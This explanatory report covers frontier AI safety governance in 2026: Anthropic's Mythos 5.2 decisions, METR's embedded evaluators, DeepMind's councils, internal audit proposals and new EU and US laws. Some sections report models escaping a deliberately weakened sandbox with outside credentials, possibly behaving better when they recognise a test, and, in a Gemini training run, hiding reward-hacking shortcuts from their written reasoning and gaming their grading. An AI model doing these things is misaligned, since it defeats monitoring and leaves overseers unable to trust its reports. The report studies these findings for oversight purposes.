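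Anthropic has disclosed some minor breaches of its own rules. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, an online post by outsiders, alleges a more important breach, that the company failed to explain on time how Mythos Preview changed its risk assessment. In May Anthropic revised its rules on such updates. People outside the company can check a publication date, but they are much less likely to spot a breach that involves judgement.

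### What the roles decided about Mythos 5.2

Test results changed who could use two of Anthropic's model releases. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. The predecessor, Mythos Preview, had gone only to a limited set of partners because Anthropic judged that its abilities had grown too much for general release.

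The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based partly on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). A model could solve most of these tasks only by escaping the sandbox.

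| Model | Tasks in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The improvement is large, but 3.1% is still about 56 escapes. The new model's output also mentioned the possibility of being in a test more often than that of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic admits that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement might therefore come from the model recognising the test.

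A harder decision was whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for automated AI research. One way to reach it is for AI to double the pace of progress. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, the models have effectively grown ninefold. A year at double the pace would bring two years' growth:

9 × 9 = 81 times

The system card for Mythos 5.2 concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told American financial regulators in documents for its stock market listing that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the filing based this "on what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress.

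Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. The policy supports this reading because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, was less forgiving. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he headed his discussion of the card's answer "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Anyone who read only the card would have missed the more important news.

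METR had already raised doubts about the models of mid-July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. It is not clear that the review caused Anthropic's change of position, because an earlier version of the filing, dated 2 November according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), had warned that the company might soon reach the threshold. METR may have told Anthropic its view privately before then.

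Reaching the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy's plans for this stage include comprehensive logs of AI development, ambitious security research and Risk Reports with outside review. Outside review is compulsory when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Deciding whether a particular model has crossed it, which the card and the filing treated separately, therefore affects how much outside review the company must accept.

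### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer to the public for its decisions but cannot publish information that would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions.

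The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may report on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of a model's architecture.

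Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say publicly that a cut was excessive. For example, if the team found that Anthropic's monitoring missed one in five dangerous actions because of how a model was built, it could publish the failure rate. If Anthropic removed the technical explanation, METR could tell readers that it was missing and whether it thought the removal was fair.

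UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why the limits on redaction matter. It came out three weeks after the announcement, under terms that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That purpose does not obviously fit the narrow categories announced in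 October, so Anthropic's wider right to redact may come from an older agreement. The new terms will have changed little if later reports lose as much evidence.

METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It has also had some influence on what Anthropic publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report twice, the second time to cover changes it expected the company to make.

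Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is slightly generous, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish. Even examiners with legal powers were slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank. But METR's staff have far more access than most outside testers and more freedom to publish than any employee. Anthropic has also asked its staff to talk to METR's staff as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

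The METR team that assesses Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR. This presumably protects Anthropic's secrets, since METR also assesses OpenAI, but it may keep METR from noticing when both companies have the same fault.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind divides safety work between groups of senior staff. Its *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, then led by the chief operating officer and the head of responsibility, which checks research and projects against Google's AI principles. An AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of very capable AI and recommends protections. Google says the Responsibility and Safety Council also helped make its robotics models safe.

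For the most serious risks, Google has a Frontier Safety Framework built around "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. Under the February 2025 version, staff test models for early signs that they are approaching a threshold. If staff find any, they write a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve. The framework's examples of these bodies are the two DeepMind councils and a compliance council elsewhere in Google. A September 2025 revision extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of models.

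Unlike OpenAI's advisers, the councils can approve plans. But the 2025 wording did not specify which council must approve a given plan, so it would be hard to say who was responsible for a bad decision. Anthropic's arrangement is clearer because it names two people. Legg and the leaders of the other council also held senior posts in the laboratory whose models they reviewed, so they had little managerial independence.

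Google's openness about its safety checks has varied. In 2025 it published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google disclosed more about a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of misbehavior. A model might write that it will make a program pass its tests by copying in the expected answers instead of solving the problem. If developers try to train out such shortcuts by penalizing what the model writes in its reasoning, it may learn to take them without mentioning them.

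*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have concluded that the training was working. To produce the second figure, Google's staff must have had a way to recognise shortcuts from the model's actions, because the shortcuts did not show up in its reasoning.

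Google presents the accident as a reason for its practice of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. The practice did not prevent the accident, because someone still had to make sure the penalty went where the developers intended. An automatic check on every training run might do this more reliably than a policy. Google deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing result, though it chose which results to publish. According to the same report, Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

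### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) quotes him accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also asked other staff to rethink their work. He left two months before his company shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

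Anthropic's reporting channel could not have settled Coxon's complaint, because it handles breaches of the policy and he objected to the race that the policy allows Anthropic to join. His post drew more than 115 million views. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees such as Coxon from raising safety concerns.

The best reply to Coxon is that Anthropic can replace him, perhaps with someone who worries less, and continue at the same speed. This reply is weaker in his case than for a safety specialist. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) notes that he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general ability. His departure removed a skilled person from the work of making models more powerful without shrinking the safety teams. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned in February,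 was a greater loss to safety work because he had led Anthropic's safeguards research. NE Herald's *‘World in peril’* (2026) reports that his letter warned of danger from AI and from other crises.

In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In a talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, he said companies race "even when they're led by people with goodwill" because those that hold back expect to disappear. He wants democratic rules that bind every company.

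The history of Anthropic's policy supports Bengio. Anthropic, whose founders were worried about AI, promised to pause if it could not make its models safe, then withdrew the promise less than three years later because its competitors might not pause. Bengio also offers an alternative through LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build safer AI and is hiring. Critics doubt that it can keep up with the leading companies, which have far more money.

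Access is the strongest argument for worried employees to stay, as the auditors' search for a planted objective suggested. Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who understand the systems and will answer awkward questions, and METR's six staff would have fewer people to ask if every worried employee left. But embedded evaluators also weaken the argument for staying, because an outsider can now see much of what an employee sees and publish what she finds, although she cannot repair a model.

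Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends working inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, examine and restrain their models, so it matters who the developers are. He also believes a careful company can start a "race to the top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices.

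In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic can lead this race only by racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to do the same. Amodei has cited costly decisions, including the delay to Mythos, as evidence of good faith. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks circumstances forced the company to make several of them.

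Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed at the company although he agrees with much of Coxon's warning. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), he put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argued that the greatest difficulties will come with models too capable for people to check. If he is right, there is still time to work on the problem, and people who can study each new model as it arrives are best placed to do so.

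The strongest reply to Hubinger starts from his own estimate of a more than one-in-ten chance of extinction. To justify staying at a company that is helping to build the technology, someone who expects this has to believe that safety work there lowers the risk by more than the company's progress raises it. Nobody has measured either effect. The case for staying may also differ between colleagues. It is stronger for a researcher whose findings lead the company to restrict a release than for one whose work mainly makes a powerful model easier to sell.

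## Internal audit and the roles that laws require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each designed their own arrangement of safety officers, advisers and councils. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, thinks AI developers should instead start with the risk structure that most large listed companies already use. Some recent laws and codes push developers in that direction, though most require a company to describe its safety roles rather than create particular ones.

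### The three lines at an AI company

In 2022 Schuett worked out who would fill each of the three lines (the people who take the risk, those who oversee it, and the internal auditors who check both).

| Line | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer |
| Second | Risk, legal and compliance teams, with a chief risk officer accountable for the whole process |
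| Third | Internal audit, under a chief audit executive |

One executive should usually hold final responsibility in the first line, because sharing it between two can leave neither feeling responsible. A team's line also depends on its powers. Lawyers belong to the first line if they decide whether a product complies with the law, and to the second if they only write opinions.

Schuett suggested that companies should probably not give second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams, because these staff rarely see themselves as managing risk. AI developers have since given such teams these duties. OpenAI's Preparedness team, for example, rated the danger of models that other people built, which is second-line work.

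Large technology companies already had internal auditors in 2022, but these auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. Smaller research laboratories generally had none. Schuett therefore advised the large companies to train some of their auditors in AI, and the smaller laboratories to hire or appoint at least one auditor.

The model's many critics object that first-line managers earn more by taking risks, that second-line staff are often too close to those managers or know too little to challenge them, and that each line may relax because it trusts the others. The second line may also not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Schuett accepts these weaknesses but thinks that they don't discredit the model as a whole and that companies should ask how to apply it well. The advice is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to test because supporters can blame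 any failure on how a company applied it.

There is a little evidence for internal audit on its own. Schuett cites a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, which compared audited and unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. Comparing units within one company removes some of the differences between companies, but the survey measured managers' impressions rather than harm. The experience of banks that had to appoint risk officers under Dodd-Frank suggests that creating a post may change very little.

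### What an auditor would add

Schuett made the fuller case for internal audit in 2023. He starts with the tests that companies use to look for dangerous abilities, which can mislead in four ways. The company may not have tested for a particular danger. A laboratory result may not predict what the model does in use. The people who interpret the result may have built the model and want to release it. And a test of behaviour does not reveal why the model behaves as it does, so a model could hide an ability.

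An auditor could examine how the company chose its tests, compare them with other developers' tests, and challenge optimistic readings of the results. She could also check whether staff follow the substance of the company's safety framework. A pause in development would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

The second benefit is a better-informed board. A chief risk officer reports to the directors on the size of the risks, and a chief audit executive tells them how reliable that report is. Schuett's example is OpenAI in November 2023. The directors dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information, and some of them then had to resign. Schuett says it is hard to know whether an internal auditor would have changed anything. But with independent evidence, the directors would at least have depended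 less on Altman for information.

Third, an auditor could receive complaints. Suppose an engineer believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and her research lead threatens to dismiss her if she speaks up. She could go to an internal auditor, who does not answer to the research lead. Because the auditor works for the company, she could share confidential details without leaking them. Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors don't usually receive such complaints.

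### Designing the function

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) turn the proposal into a set of design choices, starting with scope.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests measure dangerous abilities accurately and filters block harmful answers | Findings go out of date quickly as people discover new ways round the filters |
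| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice | Cannot show how dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Whether the right people made the release decision with the right information | Good procedures can hide technical failures |

The credit agency Equifax illustrates the last weakness. It had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it did not fix a known software flaw, which hackers used to steal customers' data in 2017. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in auditing all three levels.

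A company also has to decide whether to employ its own auditors or hire an outside firm. Its own auditors know its systems and can see secret material safely, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Auditors who come from the safety team need a period away from that work first, because they might otherwise audit controls they helped design. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it knows the company less well and may also want to sell it consulting services. Gomez and colleagues think a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists offers the most flexibility. A company can switch later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced function to a largely internal one between 2018 and 2024.

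Auditors can conclude more when the company gives them more access. Organisation charts, policies and written procedures show what the company intends to do and how. Only interviews, incident records and technical logs show what staff and systems do. The most sensitive material includes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which a thief could use to run a copy. Auditors could inspect such material on a secure computer system that prevents them from copying anything out. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should say that their assurance is limited.

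The board approves a yearly audit plan and receives the findings and managers' replies. Gomez and colleagues think AI developers should revise the plan during the year, because the risks can change within months.

### Auditing one dangerous-capability test

Suppose a company's policy requires testing whether each new model can carry out cyberattacks. The test has 200 tasks, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If it solves 30 or more, the company must add safeguards before release. The testers report that it solved 16, and the chief executive approves the launch. The internal auditor looks for evidence that staff followed each rule in the policy.

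| Rule in the policy | Evidence | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Test the version that the company will release | Digital fingerprints, short codes computed from each model's files | The fingerprints differ, because developers trained the model for two more weeks after the test |
| Allow ten attempts at each task | The raw logs of the test | The model had only three attempts, because computing time was short |
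| Use a version that rarely refuses | Transcripts of the attempts | Staff followed the rule |
| Report any departure from the policy before approval | The testers' report and the minutes of the meeting | The report arrived on time but did not mention the missing attempts |

Three attempts instead of ten might sound like a technicality. But suppose that the model solves 60 of the tasks one time in ten and never solves the others. The chance that it solves one of those 60 at least once is:

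- with ten attempts: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or about 39 tasks
- with three attempts: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27, or about 16 tasks

The model was well below the limit on the shortened test but would probably have exceeded it on the full one. Although the auditor can't be sure of the full result from the logs, she can tell the board that the shortened test does not support the decision to release the model.

She might recommend that staff repeat the test on the released version, and that the approval system reject any report with missing attempts. Managers then reply, name someone to make the changes and set a deadline, and she later checks whether the changes were made. If the policy had allowed three attempts, she would have reported that the rule was badly designed, rather than that staff had broken it.

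Timing limits what the auditor can achieve. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allows 100 working days for an audit of this kind, or about ten weeks for two auditors. By their figures, major models come out roughly every 110 days, so her findings could easily arrive after the launch and mainly improve the test of the next model. Even the shorter reviews that auditors use for urgent problems take six to eight weeks. A second-line reviewer should therefore check the logs and fingerprints before every release, and the auditor should check that the reviewer does so.

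### Schuett's own doubts

Schuett raises three objections to his proposal. The first is that auditors may annoy researchers and executives, and an audit that exposes a poor test could delay a release by weeks or months. He replies that such a delay benefits society and may benefit the company too. His example is Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is only partly relevant, because investors could see Bard's mistakes and are much less likely to punish a company for a dangerous ability that nobody has discovered.

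Senior managers can also use informal influence to capture the auditors, even when the auditors formally report to the board. Schuett proposes adding outside auditors and testers, which helps if they have enough access and do not depend on the same managers for their next contract.

His third objection is that the benefits depend on the auditors' skill, and few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. He suggests that companies train auditors in AI, train AI specialists in auditing, and use AI tools to help them. A large company could probably solve this problem by paying enough. The shortage of agreed methods would be harder to solve. Financial auditors can compare accounts with an accounting standard, but there is no equally settled standard for testing an AI model.

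Schuett concludes that these limitations do not outweigh the benefits, but that society should not rely on companies to adopt internal audit voluntarily.

### What the laws and codes demand

The table covers the two main sources of EU duties on internal roles and the two US state laws on the most advanced AI.

| Source | Named role | Independence | Resources | Stop authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
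| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Yes, on its standard route | Risk oversight separate from research and product development | Staff, money, information and computing power | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 17 | No, but the company must set out who is responsible for what | No | The company must have a procedure for managing them | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No, but it protects some safety staff who report dangers | No | No |
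| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | No |

#### The EU's Code of Practice

The Code is the most specific of the four. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm ("systemic risk"). Companies can show they meet these duties by following the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission's power to enforce these duties was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

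The text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility in much the same way as the three lines model. Regulators presume that a company has complied if it does all of the following:

- gives a board committee or another suitable independent body oversight of systemic risk
- makes the executives who run research and products responsible for managing the risks that they create
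- gives another executive, such as a chief risk officer, the job of monitoring those risks, with no responsibility for research or product development
- appoints someone, such as a chief audit executive, to give the board assurance, with the support of an internal audit function or its equivalent

A company can choose a different arrangement, but it then has to show that it is adequate. The separation in the third item could matter at OpenAI, where one executive was reportedly due to take charge of both research and safety. If that happened, OpenAI would need someone else to monitor the risks to benefit from the presumption.

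Signatories also promise to give these people adequate staff, money, information and computing power, though the Code does not say how much is adequate. Jan Leike could have cited such a promise when his team at OpenAI struggled to get computing power. The Code lists the absence of retaliation as an example of a healthy risk culture, not as a separate rule. The experts who led the drafting thought existing legal protection for whistleblowers had gaps, and asked the EU's AI Office to open a channel for them.

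A signatory has to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. If a model exceeds that level, the signatory has to strengthen the safeguards and assess the model again. The company makes these judgements itself, and no member of staff gains the power to stop a release.

#### Article 17 of the AI Act

Article 17 covers a different group of companies, those that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It is binding and requires these companies to have a documented quality management system. The system must include procedures for testing before, during and after development, and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

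A company that sells recruitment software could meet this duty by making its head of product responsible for both the launch date and the safety checks. The article requires her responsibilities to be clear but does not require her to be independent.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. Under amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, the duty begins by 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and by 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

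#### California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out. A company could meet the governance requirement by describing either a powerful safety officer or a committee of product managers.

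But the company must also follow the framework it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If the published framework included the rule about attempts, the missing attempts in the cyberattack test could therefore break the law as well as company policy. This gives companies a reason to hire auditors, but also to publish vaguer rules.

SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A red team member would qualify, but a salesperson who saw the same document might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to officers and directors. An auditor could easily check whether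 those updates went out, but it would be harder to tell whether employees trust the channel, and many at Boeing did not trust theirs.

The RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027. The bill legislators passed six months earlier would have required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance, and would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with the governor brought the law much closer to California's. It requires developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and creates a state office to oversee them. Unlike California's law, it does not require an internal channel for whistleblowers.

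### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside companies

In November 2026 Amodei outlined federal legislation that would go further than these laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises its five elements:

1. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
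3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of its employees.
4. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Amodei had described the evaluators' work in September. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. This overlaps with an internal auditor's job, and an evaluator could have found the missing attempts in the cyberattack test. Unlike an internal auditor, who reports to the board, an evaluator can warn the public. In Amodei's plan, only the government can halt a release.

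Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents the five elements as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. The duties in California and New York could therefore continue alongside the new ones.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, considers the plan too weak and wants a ban on AI that people cannot control. Others suspect that the plan would mainly benefit Anthropic.

### The charge of regulatory capture

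Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, alleged regulatory capture in September in response to Amodei's first essay. Axios reported in December that he had made the same accusation about the November plan. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his September post. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the industry and can slow down without anyone's permission. He also called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and objected to such evaluators policing weaker competitors.

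Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a start-up cannot. For example, audits costing $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 10% at one that earns $50 million. The column favors product liability over audits, so that companies pay for the harm their products do.

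Lawmakers can largely solve the cost problem by exempting small companies. For a company at California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, the same audits would cost 1% of that revenue. Product liability works best when victims can identify the harm and its cause, and when the company can afford to pay. Liability would be a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that bankrupted the company responsible.

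The objection about independence is harder to answer, because Anthropic chose METR, and a company that chooses its evaluators can avoid strict ones. METR has offered some reassurance by publishing doubts about Anthropic's conclusion on automated AI research, but that doesn't guarantee that every company will choose an equally frank evaluator.

Anthropic had already proposed a remedy in June. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's framework for federal law would require evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them to keep companies from shopping for a lenient one. If the government assigned the evaluators and a levy on all large developers funded them, they would also be financially independent. The developers would still have an interest in who ran the system, so the government would need enough experts of its own to judge the evaluators' work.

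Sacks's advice to slow down without waiting for a law also has some merit, and Anthropic has partly followed it by delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But this delay does not bind its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of regulatory capture. His proposal could serve Anthropic's interests and still reduce risk, so who pays, who chooses the evaluators and which companies are exempt matter more than his motives.
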